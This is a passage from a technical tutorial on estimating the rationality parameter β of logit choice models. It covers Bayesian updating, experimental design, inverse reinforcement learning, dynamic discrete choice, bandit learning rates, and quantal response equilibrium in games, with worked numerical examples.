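Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, a paper at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, give an early example of updating β as actions arrive. If the menu never changes, the posterior after any number of choices is proportional to

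exp(βu) / [Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)]ⁿ

where n counts the choices and u is the agent's total payoff plus a starting value that sets the prior. Each new choice adds its payoff to u and 1 to n. With several recurring menus, the observer keeps a separate count for each.

Their example has payoffs of 0, 2 and 10 and a prior proportional to exp(−0.1β), which has a mean of 10.

| Choices observed | Mean of β | Predicted chance of the best option |
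|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 98.8% |
| 3, all optimal | 10.25 | 99.6% |
| 30, all optimal | 10.53 | 99.96% |
| 3, each option once | 0.107 | 55.2% |
| 30, each option ten times | 0.033 | 40.3% |

The prior that Guo and Gmytrasiewicz call uninformative, because it is almost flat, predicts near-perfect play before the agent has made any choices. Thirty optimal choices barely change the mean. With a gap of 8 between the two best options, those choices rule out β below about 0.5 but cannot distinguish between higher values, where the posterior keeps the shape of the prior. If the prior mean were 1 instead of 10, the same 30 choices would give a posterior mean of about 1.5. Because the posterior mean after a perfect record depends mostly on the prior, an observer who reports it should also show how it changes with a different prior.

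A flat prior from zero to infinity does not help with a perfect record. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz show that their formula defines a proper distribution only if u is less than n times the best payoff. With a flat prior, a perfect record does not meet this condition, so the method fails just as maximum likelihood does.

If the payoffs can take any value, no fixed set of running totals is enough to summarize the past choices. The observer can instead use a grid of β values, storing one probability for each value, multiplying it by the model's probability of each new choice, and rescaling the results to add up to one. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used this method to keep a small drone away from a walking person. About ten values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, were enough to improve significantly on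 a fixed value. When the person stepped around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include, the probability moved to lower values of β, and the predicted positions spread out. Fisac and colleagues therefore interpret β as confidence in the model rather than as the person's rationality.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tracks β together with the person's destination. In its example of a grocery shopper, β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, and every combination of β and destination starts with equal probability. If a person with one known goal faces pairs of options whose payoffs differ by 2, five optimal choices raise the probability of β = 1.5 to 75%. One mistake then cuts it to 32% and makes β = 0.5 the most likely value. With so few values, the estimate changes quickly, but it can't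 exceed 1.5 even if the person's true β is 5.

People's behaviour changes, and a posterior based on a long record is slow to reflect the change. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues move the posterior probabilities slightly towards equal values, which gives older choices less weight. The estimate then responds faster but never becomes as precise as one that weights all choices equally.

### Choosing informative decisions

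The Fisher information is a sum over decisions, so the observer can calculate how much each one contributes. For two options with a payoff gap Δ, the contribution is

Δ²p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the better option. If the gap is tiny, the agent is close to tossing a coin whatever its β. If the gap is huge, the agent takes the better option whatever its β, unless β is very small. The most informative gap lies between these extremes, and setting the derivative to zero puts it where βΔ × (2p − 1) = 2. The solution is βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the agent takes the better option 92% of the time.

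| βΔ | Chance of the better option | Choices for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73% | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 238 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 228 |
| 3 | 95% | 246 |
| 4 | 98% | 354 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1,126 |

Reducing the standard error to 10% of β takes about 230 choices even with the best utility gaps between options, and reducing it to 20% takes about 57. These numbers change little when β times the gap is between 2 and 3, so the gap need not be exact.

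Adding another poor option reduces the number of choices needed. With one good option and two equally poor ones, roughly 130 choices are enough, and the best value of βΔ rises to about 2.66. But if the agent treats the two poor options as one instead of evaluating them separately, the extra option biases β̂, as the duplicate card did.

The best gap depends on β, which the observer does not know. In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006) reviewed this problem for a wide class of models that includes logistic regression, and judged it largely unresolved in general. The experimenter can design for a best guess of β, average over a prior for β, or update the design as data arrive.

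When β is the only parameter being estimated, choosing the utility gap from a poor guess of β can lose much of the information. If the true β is half the guess, each choice gives 58% of the best attainable information, and if it is double the guess, 42%. If it is ten times the guess, the agent almost never errs, and the choices give practically no information beyond a lower bound on β. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) found a smaller loss for a logistic model, where a fixed design kept about 94% of the best attainable efficiency under a wide prior on the slope. But that design estimates an intercept as well as a slope, and its feature is confined to a fixed range.

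Adjusting the gaps as data arrive avoids most of this loss. Suppose the first 20 choices, at a gap of $1, are all optimal. Firth's penalty gives a provisional β of 3.71 per dollar, so the next gap should be 2.4/3.71, or about 65 cents. If the agent then takes the better option in 17 of the next 20 choices, the maximum likelihood estimate from all 40 choices is finite, at 3.39 with a standard error of 0.85, and the next gap should be about 71 cents. The likelihood formula stays the same even though earlier choices determined the later menus, because each factor is the probability of a choice given its menu.

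Using a single gap throughout would be a mistake, however good the guess. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) notes that designs robust to a wrong guess typically use more distinct settings than the best design for one parameter value. Several gaps also let the observer check the logit rule. With two options and one gap, the rule can exactly match any share of choices that favor the better option, so the observer could never detect that it is wrong.

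## Fitting agents that learn or plan ahead

In the card game, the observer can look up each card's payoff. In a maze or a slot-machine game, the agent instead compares values that it has worked out by planning or learned from past rewards. If those values depend on β or another unknown parameter, the log-likelihood may not be concave.

Suppose an agent can take option B, which gives a reward of 1.5 and ends the task, or option A, which leads to a second choice between rewards of 0 and 2. The value of A depends on what the agent expects to do next.

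### Optimal action values

An agent that expects to choose perfectly at the second step values A at 2. It then applies the logit choice rule to 2 and 1.5, so it takes A with probability 1/[1 + exp(−0.5β)]. If it takes A 65 times out of 100, β̂ is log(65/35)/0.5, or 1.24.

Optimal action values do not depend on β, so the observer can solve the task once and then treat every state as a menu with fixed payoffs. The variance proof therefore applies, and the log-likelihood is concave in β. Discounting and chance events change the values but do not make them depend on β.

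Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this choice model but take the temperature as given and estimate the weights of an unknown reward function. Changing the weights alters the payoffs and can also change which plan is best, so each optimal value is the maximum of several linear functions of the weights. Such a maximum is convex, so the log-likelihood need not be concave in the weights, although it is concave in β.

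An agent of this kind overestimates how well it will choose later. At β = 0.3, it picks the option worth 2 only 65% of the time after taking A. A therefore yields 1.29 on average, and B would be better, but the agent still takes A 54% of the time.

### Planning for later noise

A planner can instead allow for its own noise. The usual model replaces the value of the best option in a state with a soft value:

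V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp[βQ(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate payoff of action a plus the expected soft value of the next state. The agent applies the logit choice rule to these Q-values. Soft values are standard in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Some measures of goal-directedness also use them. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) model the agent as maximising its total payoff plus a bonus for randomising. They fix the scale and estimate reward weights, but if the only feature is a known payoff, its weight is β.

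The soft value of a choice can exceed the best available payoff. At β = 0.97, for example, the soft value of a choice between payoffs of 0 and 2 is 2.14, which is the 1.75 the agent would earn on average plus the bonus of 0.39.

| β | Takes A, optimal values | Takes A, soft values | Takes the 2 after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.18 | 52.2% | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| 0.55 | 56.8% | 63.7% | 75.0% |
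| 0.97 | 61.9% | 65.0% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 73.5% | 98.2% |

With soft values, an agent with β = 0 takes A two-thirds of the time because two of the three complete paths begin with A. As β rises, the agent takes A less often at first and then more often. The log odds of A against B are log[1 + exp(2β)] − 1.5β, and their slope with respect to β is the average payoff after A minus B's payoff of 1.5. The slope is negative below β = 0.55 because the agent picks the payoff of 0 often enough to keep the average after A below 1.5.

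If the observer sees only first moves and the agent takes A 65% of the time, β = 0.18 and β = 0.97 fit equally well. The log-likelihood has two equal peaks, so it is not concave.

To see why, write W(s) for βV(s). The log-probability of an action is

log P(a) = βQ(s, a) − W(s)

At the last decision, the Qs are fixed payoffs, so W is the log of a sum of exponentials and is convex in β. One step earlier, βQ is a straight line plus an average of convex functions, so it is convex too. The log of a sum of exponentials stays convex when the exponents are convex, so W is convex at every step. The log-probability is one convex function minus another, so it can curve either way. With fixed payoffs, the first function is a straight line, so the log-probability is concave.

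In the example, the log-probability of A is

log[1 + exp(2β)] − log[1 + exp(1.5β) + exp(2β)]

The first term adds up the continuations that the observer did not see. It is a log of summed exponentials with a plus sign, like the term that made the log-likelihood non-concave for an agent with lapses.

With 100 first moves, the log-likelihood dips by only 0.04 between its two peaks. The dip would need about 5,200 first moves to reach the usual cut-off of 1.92. A larger problem than the two peaks is that first moves contain very little information about β. With 100 of them, the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum for every β from 0 to about 2.05.

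Two peaks can occur without the bonus. An agent that regards its noise as mistakes would value A at the average payoff it expects to earn there. If such an agent takes A 49% of the time, β = 0.10 and β = 0.43 fit equally well.

### Recording whole trajectories

The two values of β in the first example imply different second choices. Out of 65 agents that took A, about 38 would then pick the 2 if β were 0.18, and about 57 would if β were 0.97. Recording the second choices distinguishes the two values and makes the log-likelihood concave again.

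In a deterministic task without discounting, an action with payoff r that leads to state s′ has log-probability βr + W(s′) − W(s). The next action starts from s′, so its log-probability contains −W(s′), which cancels the same term in the previous one. When the observer adds up a complete trajectory, only the start is left:

log P(trajectory) = β × (total payoff) − W(s₀)

The first term is linear in β and W(s₀) is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave. Gleave and Toyer prove that in this setting the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total payoff, so the agent behaves as if it made a single logit choice among all complete trajectories.

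The example has three paths, worth 2, 0 and 1.5. If the agent follows them 57, 8 and 35 times, its total payoff is 166.5, and setting the expected total equal to this gives β̂ = 0.98 with a standard error of 0.18. If it follows them 38, 27 and 35 times, its first moves are the same, but β̂ is 0.17.

With discounting, the path formula no longer holds, but the log-likelihood is still concave. If the agent multiplies later values by a discount factor γ, each later state adds a term −(1 − γ)W(s′) to the log-likelihood, which is concave because W is convex. Gleave and Toyer restore the link to the path formula with a "discounted likelihood", which raises the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ. They note that the result is not a proper probability distribution. It also gives less weight to later choices, so the ordinary likelihood is better for an observer who only wants β.

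A record that stops early causes more trouble, because the W of the last observed state enters with a plus sign and no other term cancels it.

### Chance transitions

When the next state is partly random, the values no longer cancel exactly, because the agent plans with the average of W over the possible next states, but the record contains only the state that occurred. Gleave and Toyer show that this difference is zero in expectation if the transitions follow the model, but not in a finite sample.

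Suppose option A now leads to a coin toss. Heads gives the choice between 0 and 2, and tails pays 1. Each time the agent takes A, the log-likelihood gains half of log[1 + exp(2β)], because heads has probability one half. Each time heads comes up, the second choice subtracts log[1 + exp(2β)]. If at least half of the tosses are heads, these terms add up to zero or a negative multiple of log[1 + exp(2β)], and the log-likelihood is concave. If fewer are heads, their sum is convex and may create a second peak. In a long record, the sum is small relative to the number of decisions.

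Gleave and Toyer warn that extending the path formula to random transitions by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of its chance outcomes describes a risk-seeking agent. Suppose an agent chooses between a lottery that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and a certain payoff of 1.5. At β = 3, the path formula predicts that the agent takes the lottery 69% of the time, as if it could partly control the outcome. An agent that averages over the outcomes values the lottery at 1 and takes it 18% of the time. The 2019 paper *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two models are identical when transitions are deterministic.

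### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists arrived at soft values in a different way. In 1987 John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace a bus's engine. An old engine costs more to run, but a new one is expensive. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things about each decision that the data didn't include, and represented them with Gumbel errors. If the errors have mean zero, the soft value is the average, over the errors, of the highest payoff plus error among the options. The bonus in the soft value is then a real benefit of having two options, because Zurcher will know more about them when he chooses.

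Models of this kind are called dynamic discrete choice models. Rust's method of fitting them solves the whole planning problem again for every trial value of the parameters. Mileage varies by chance, so the values cancel only approximately. The running and replacement costs were also unknown, so, as with the commuters, an observer has to know at least one cost in dollars to estimate β.

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller later found a way to avoid solving the planning problem. The analyst estimates the later choice probabilities from the data and then treats them as fixed. In the example with three paths, 57 of the 65 agents that took A went on to pick the 2. The average payoff after A is therefore 1.754, and β times the bonus is 0.373, the entropy of those proportions. The log odds of A become 1.754β + 0.373 − 1.5β, which is linear in β, so the log-likelihood of the first moves is concave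 with these numbers fixed. It peaks at β = 0.97, and the false solution at 0.18 disappears. The method needs enough later choices to estimate their probabilities well.

Transport researchers apply the same idea to journeys, treating each road link as an action. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) traces these recursive models to Rust, and Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, connect them to inverse reinforcement learning. The models' main advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to list the possible routes, which can be too many to count.

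*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity models, cautions that this solves the problem of listing routes but not every behavioural problem. Two routes that differ by a single side street count as separate options, as the duplicate cards did. One extension in the review lets the scale of the errors vary between links, which allows more realistic substitution between routes. But a state's value then has a different multiplier before and after the traveller reaches it, so the terms no longer cancel.

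### Learning from rewards

In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, the agent chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards it has to discover. A common model updates the value of an option after each reward:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reward

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α near 1, the agent remembers little except the last reward. Standard Q-learning updates only the chosen option's value, while the forgetting version also multiplies the other options' values by 1 − α.

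If the observer knows α, the starting values and the rewards, the observer can compute every later value. Each choice is then a logit choice with fixed payoffs, so the log-likelihood is concave in β. This holds even though earlier choices affect later values, just as it held when earlier choices determined later menus.

When α is unknown, the log-likelihood is not concave in α and β in general. Suppose the agent starts with values of zero, receives one reward of 1 point, and then chooses between the rewarded option and another. The log odds of repeating the rewarded option are αβ. If the agent repeats it, the log-likelihood is −0.693 at α = β = 0 and −0.127 at α = 1 and β = 2. If the log-likelihood were concave, its value at the midpoint, α = 0.5 and β = 1, would be at least the average of these two values, −0.410, but it is −0.474.

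This choice also cannot separate the two parameters, because it depends only on their product. A slow learner that responds strongly to small differences in value looks the same as a fast learner that responds weakly. Reverdy and Leonard note that the model would be linear in two parameters if the observer knew the agent's values just before the latest update. Normally the observer knows only the starting values, and the model's dependence on α becomes more complicated with every trial.

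### Solving for β at each learning rate

The observer can treat the learning rate α like an unknown discount rate and avoid a joint search by trying a grid of α values and solving for β at each one. Plotting the resulting profile likelihood against α shows how well the data separate the two parameters.

For example, an agent that follows the forgetting model plays 100 rounds, each starting afresh. In each round, it receives 1 point for the left option, then makes two free choices that bring no reward. It chooses left in 73 of the first free choices and 62 of the second. The log odds of choosing left are αβ for the first free choice and α(1 − α)β for the second.

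| α | Best β | αβ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.78 | −125.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.89 | −125.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.99 | −124.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.06 | −125.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.04 | −126.5 |

The log-likelihood peaks at α = 0.51 and β = 1.96, but the peak is on a long ridge. All five rows have log-likelihoods within 1.92 of the maximum. Along the ridge, β changes more than sixfold while αβ stays between about 0.8 and 1.1. As α approaches zero and β grows without limit, the log-likelihood falls only to −126.1, so these 200 choices don't give an upper limit on β.

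The standard error of β̂ is 0.80 when α is unknown, but would be 0.40 if the observer knew that α was 0.5. It can help to report αβ as well, since the data determine the product better than either parameter alone. More data shorten the ridge. With 1,000 rounds in the same proportions, learning rates of 0.3 and 0.7 would both be outside the cut-off.

Many researchers search over the learning rate and temperature together. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* evaluates the likelihood at 10,000 combinations of 100 learning rates and 100 temperatures, with the temperatures drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. About half of these temperatures correspond to a β below 0.2, and only about a tenth to a β above 1. Solving for β at each of the 100 learning rates would take less computation, and the result would not depend on which temperatures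 were drawn.

A grid over all the parameters makes more sense for an epsilon-greedy agent, which takes the option it values most except on a fixed share of trials, when it chooses at random. Its likelihood changes in steps, like the score that Yang and colleagues used for prospect theory. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) fits such agents on a grid with about 80 learning rates, and warns that the best grid point is an approximation and does not prove that the estimate is unique.

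### Linearising a bandit model

Another approach is to replace the learned values with a linear approximation. Reverdy and Leonard did this for a model of people searching a grid of 100 squares for points. The simulated agent starts with beliefs about the average reward and its own uncertainty, and updates them by Bayes' rule. It values each square by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The unknowns to estimate are the noise in its choices and the two numbers that describe its starting beliefs.

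These values are nonlinear in the starting beliefs, so Reverdy and Leonard linearized them around a guess for those beliefs. The approximate model is a logit model with three weights, so its log-likelihood is concave.

For simulated agents with informative starting beliefs, the method's estimates converged to the true parameters from two different initial guesses, and the 95% intervals contained the true values after 30 choices. The method did much worse when the agent had only weak starting beliefs. That agent spent most of its first 100 choices exploring almost at random, which revealed little about its parameters. One estimate stayed biased, and the intervals for the other two were many orders of magnitude wider than the parameters.

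Reverdy and Leonard suggest trying two guesses and keeping the estimate with the higher likelihood. The observer should calculate that likelihood with the original model, because each tangent gives a slightly different approximate model. They concede that without a good way to choose a guess, the method is no better than any other local search.

Reverdy and Leonard also fitted their model to the choices of 326 people, 70 of whom performed well. The good performers had a higher estimated temperature and more uncertain estimated starting beliefs than the rest, both of which encourage exploration. A low β in a learning task can therefore be part of a good strategy. However, Reverdy and Leonard used one guess for the good performers and another for the rest, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the approximation.

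### The inverse bandit problem

*Solving Inverse Problem for Multi-armed Bandits via Convex Optimization* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025) gives a way to check whether a fit is the best possible. In the forgetting model, a reward received k trials before the latest one has a weight of αβ(1 − α)ᵏ in the current choice, so the weights shrink by the same factor at every step. The paper drops that requirement and allows any nonnegative weights that never increase with age. Because the log odds are linear in the weights, the problem becomes an ordinary logit model with a concave log-likelihood.

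The looser model includes every combination of α and β, so no combination can have a higher log-likelihood than the model's maximum. In the second step, the observer looks for the α and β whose weights are closest to the fitted ones. If the weights match exactly, the observer has found the global maximum. In the example with 100 rounds, the fitted weights are log(73/27) = 0.99 and log(62/38) = 0.49. The second divided by the first is also 0.49, and this ratio equals 1 − α, so the observer can find the peak of the ridge without a search.

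Zhu and Boedecker simulated 1,000 agents, each making 200 choices between two options. The gap between the ceiling and the fit was mostly below 5 log-likelihood units. A gap of 5 rules out a disastrous fit, but other parameters could still fit significantly better. A standard local search from ten random starting points did worse and tended to underestimate both α and β. An error along the ridge would lower one and raise the other, so underestimating both suggests that some searches stopped too early. They could have stopped at α = β = 0, for example, where the log-likelihood is flat in both directions.

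In a follow-up, *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) compared the convex method with eight local solvers and with Bayesian sampling. In the two-option task, sampling was the most accurate, and the convex method and local search were about equally good, which weakens the case against local search. The main advantage they claim for the convex method is speed. For the simplest model it took about 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per agent, against 0.4 for local search and 1.4 for sampling. All the methods were given the range from which the true β came, which cuts off the far end of the ridge, but an observer of a real agent doesn't know that range.

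Zhu and colleagues also fitted 64 sessions in which mice chose between two water spouts, with the rewarded spout switching three times per session. Including more than five past trials improved the fit very little. The loosened model had the highest log-likelihood, but this is expected given its extra freedom and is not evidence that the mice depart from the forgetting model.

### Testing recovery

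Before interpreting α̂ and β̂, the observer should check whether the method can recover known values. To do this, the observer simulates agents with a range of learning rates and βs on the same task, with the same number of trials as the real data, and fits each one. A plot of estimated against true values shows where the method fails. A high correlation between them is not enough, because the correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true value.

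*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, a study of how people learn from wins and losses, ran this test with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and β from 1 to 36. The method recovered β and separate learning rates for wins and losses well unless β was very low. At β = 0 the agent ignores its learned values, so its choices contain no information about its learning rates.

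Some learning rates are impossible to tell apart, however long the record. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a two-option bandit in which the agent decides without noise but sometimes carries out the wrong action. The bandit is symmetric, so a missing reward on one option counts in favour of the other. Suppose such an agent updates its confidence that the left option is better, a number between 0 and 1, with a fixed learning rate, and decides on left whenever that confidence is above one half. With any learning rate above 0.5, the latest outcome outweighs everything before it. The agent therefore decides to repeat a rewarded action and to switch after an unrewarded one, whether its learning rate is 0.6 or 0.9. Under the logit rule, the choice probabilities also depend on how far the confidence is from one half, so the two learning rates give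 different predictions.

Extra parameters make recovery worse. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which fits models of how people value outcomes for others, the average correlation between true and estimated parameters fell from 0.97 with one parameter to 0.44 with nine. Zhu and colleagues saw a related problem in a ten-option task with 20 learning rates and 20 βs. Several methods predicted the choices about equally well but differed in how accurately they recovered the parameters, so different parameters probably produce much the same behaviour. They report a typical error per parameter below 1, which is no reassurance for a learning rate because it can only lie between 0 and 1.

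### Agents that learn and plan

Recovery tests assume that the observer has the right model of the agent. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared several models of people who both learn and plan. Participants chose repeatedly among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes, and after each flight they learned whether it was on time. An airline that did well on one route was likely to do well on others, so experience on earlier routes was useful on later ones.

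One model started afresh on each route. Another carried all the remaining uncertainty about each airline into its planning for the next route. Models in between approximated that uncertainty with a limited number of random draws. The model with a single draw predicted participants' choices best. More draws brought the model closer to ideal planning but worsened the fit, and the model needed more decision noise to resemble the participants.

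An observer who fitted only the ideal planner would have judged these people's choices to be noisier than the best-fitting model implies, because part of the estimated noise would have come from the observer's assumption about how they planned.

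## Fitting players whose payoffs depend on each other

In a game, the value of an option depends on what the other players do, and they may be responding to the agent. The observer can fit the logit choice rule to each player, but first has to decide which payoffs to use. Game theorists write the inverse temperature as λ instead of β.

### An opponent with a known strategy

In a lopsided version of matching pennies, one player, Row, chooses Up or Down, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the payoff table lists Row's payoff first.

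| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose a computer plays Column and chooses Left 40% of the time, and Row knows this. Up is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average, and Down is worth 0.6. Row faces an ordinary decision with a payoff gap of 1. If Row plays Up 73 times out of 100, λ̂ is log(73/27), or 0.99.

Yang and colleagues' airport game is of this kind, because the attacker sees the guard probabilities before choosing a gate. Their estimate was 0.55 per point, and data from an earlier experiment by James Pita and colleagues gave 0.76.

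Yang and colleagues then used both estimates to place the guards. Their defender has three guards for eight gates and chooses the probability of guarding each gate to maximise its expected payoff against a logit attacker. This is harder than fitting λ because the defender's payoff is not concave in those probabilities. They ran a local search from 300 random starting points and kept the best result.

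To test the strategies, the researchers recruited new participants online to play the attacker. There were seven sets of payoffs with ten defender strategies for each, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 games. Each person played 40 games in one of 40 orders, earned a cent per point on top of a fixed fee, and learned the results only at the end. The table shows the number of payoff sets in which the strategy based on λ = 0.55 earned the defender significantly more than a rival strategy, at the 10% level.

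| Rival strategy | Attacker it assumes | Significant wins, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Opens the gate that is worst for the defender | 7 |
| DOBSS | Always opens the gate with the highest expected payoff | 6 |
| COBRA | Misjudges the probabilities and may open any gate close to the best | 5 |
| Prospect theory, published parameters | Opens the gate with the highest prospect-theory value | 7 |
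| The same, allowing near-ties | Opens any gate close to the highest prospect-theory value | 4 |

COBRA and the near-tie strategy divide the gates into those an attacker might open and those it would not, and leave the second group almost unguarded. In one payoff set, a gate offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, and both strategies guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of participants opened it, and the defender lost 6 points each time it was unguarded. A logit attacker opens every gate with some probability, so the logit defender keeps some protection on gates that are unattractive to the attacker but where a successful attack would lose the defender many points.

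The strategies based on λ = 0.55 and λ = 0.76 did about equally well, so the defender did not need a precise estimate. The form of the payoff mattered more in some games. Participants chose the gate with the fewest guards more often than its expected payoff justified. When Yang and colleagues added a term for this, they estimated λ = 0.60 and a bonus of 0.77 in the exponent for the least guarded gate, which has the same effect as adding about 1.3 points to its expected payoff. In a second experiment with four new payoff sets, the defender that allowed for the bonus did significantly better in two. In those two, the plain logit defender had left the fewest guards at a gate where an attack carried a large penalty for the defender, and more than 10% of participants opened it.

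### Quantal response equilibrium

If a person plays Column, Row isn't told the probability of Left. Each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium for such players. In this equilibrium, every player follows a noisy choice rule and has correct beliefs about the others' choice probabilities, including how likely they are to make mistakes.

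Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up is worth 4q to Row and Down is worth 1 − q, so Up's advantage is 5q − 1. Left's advantage for Column is 1 − 2p. With the logit rule and the same λ for both players, an equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations at once:

log [p/(1 − p)] = λ(5q − 1)

log [q/(1 − q)] = λ(1 − 2p)

As λ grows without limit, the solutions approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy. This game has only one, with q = 0.2, which makes Up and Down equally good for Row, and p = 0.5, which makes Left and Right equally good for Column.

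| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.372 | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 39.1% |
| 1.4 | 73.2% | 34.3% |
| 2.14 | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 62.6% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 53.4% | 20.1% |
| Infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

When λ is small, Column plays Left nearly half the time, so Up is worth much more than Down and Row plays it more often. Column responds by playing Left less often, which reduces the advantage of Up. Beyond λ = 1.4, that advantage shrinks faster than Row's precision grows, and the probability of Up falls back to one half.

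In the Nash equilibrium, the size of Row's prize doesn't affect how Row plays. Row would play Up half the time whether (Up, Left) paid 4 or 400, because Row's probabilities must keep Column indifferent. People do respond to the size of their own prize, as the logit equilibrium predicts at every positive, finite λ.

Some games have several equilibria at the same λ. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each receives 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Up to λ = 2, the only logit equilibrium is for each driver to choose a side at random with equal probability. At λ = 3 there are three equilibria. Each driver keeps left 50% of the time in one, 93% in another and 7% in the third. An observer who fits such a game has to compute the likelihood of the observed choices under each equilibrium.

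### Two likelihoods for the same record

Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, compare two ways to estimate λ. The simpler one is the plug-in method, which they call the empirical payoff approach. It replaces each player's beliefs with the opponents' observed frequencies. If Column played Left 22% of the time, the observer values Up at 0.88 and Down at 0.78 and fits the logit rule to Row's choices as if Column's probabilities were fixed. The observer then does the same for Column, using Row's frequencies, and adds the two log-likelihoods.

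Once the observer has computed the frequencies, the payoffs are fixed numbers, so the plug-in log-likelihood is concave in λ. At a positive, finite estimate, the players' combined payoff equals its expected value under the model, as with a single agent.

In the other method, the observer solves the game for each trial value of λ and uses the equilibrium probabilities as the model's predictions for the recorded choices. The expected payoffs now change with λ because the opponents' predicted behaviour does. The variance proof requires fixed payoffs, so it no longer applies.

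Suppose the observer sees only Row's choices, and Row played Up 626 times out of 1,000. The equilibrium log-likelihood has two equal peaks, at λ of about 0.37 and about 5, because both values predict 62.6% Up. The log-likelihood is about 27 units lower between the peaks, near λ = 1.4. The observer can't tell from Row's choices whether both players are noisy or both are precise, no matter how many rounds are recorded.

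Column's choices can distinguish λ = 0.37 from λ = 5, because the model predicts that Column plays Left 47.7% of the time at λ = 0.37 and 22.1% at λ = 5. If Column played Left 220 times out of 1,000, Column's part of the log-likelihood is 141 units higher at λ = 5 than at λ = 0.37. If Column played Left 477 times, it is 159 units lower at λ = 5. In either case, the combined log-likelihood has a single peak, close to the right value.

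The plug-in method needs the frequency with which Column plays Left from the start, because Row's payoffs depend on it. If Column plays Left 47.7% of the time, Up's advantage is 1.385, and Row's choices alone give λ̂ = 0.37. If Column plays Left 22% of the time, the advantage is only 0.1, and the same choices give λ̂ = 5.2.

Even with data from both players, the log-likelihood can have more than one peak. Bland and Turocy report that multiple local maxima are common in equilibrium estimation and occur in this game. For example, suppose that out of 100 choices each, Row plays Up 50 times and Column plays Left 34 times. No λ fits both frequencies. Random play (λ = 0) and Nash play (infinite λ) both match Row's frequency, but random play predicts too many Left choices and Nash play too few. Values in between predict too many Up choices. The log-likelihood is −138.6 at zero, −145.4 at λ = 1.5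 and −138.8 at infinity, so λ̂ is zero. If Column had played Left 33 times instead of 34, λ̂ would be infinite.

An observer who reported only the estimate would describe one of these two nearly identical records as completely random play and the other as perfectly rational play. Plotting the log-likelihood reveals the problem. With a shared λ, the model predicts that Row will favour Up at every noise level except the two extremes, but this Row did not favour Up.

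### Bias, precision and computing time

If the recorded frequencies are exactly a logit equilibrium with finite λ, both methods return that λ. Frequencies converge as the record grows, so both estimates converge to the true λ if the model is correct. In a finite record, or when the players aren't in equilibrium, the two estimates can differ greatly.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the matching-pennies game to data from an experiment by Jack Ochs. They converted the payoffs so that Column's prize of 1 was worth as much as Row's prize of 4. Bland and Turocy reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates and added the plug-in estimates, in the same converted units.

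| Periods | Up | Left | λ̂, equilibrium | λ̂, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | Infinite | 0 |

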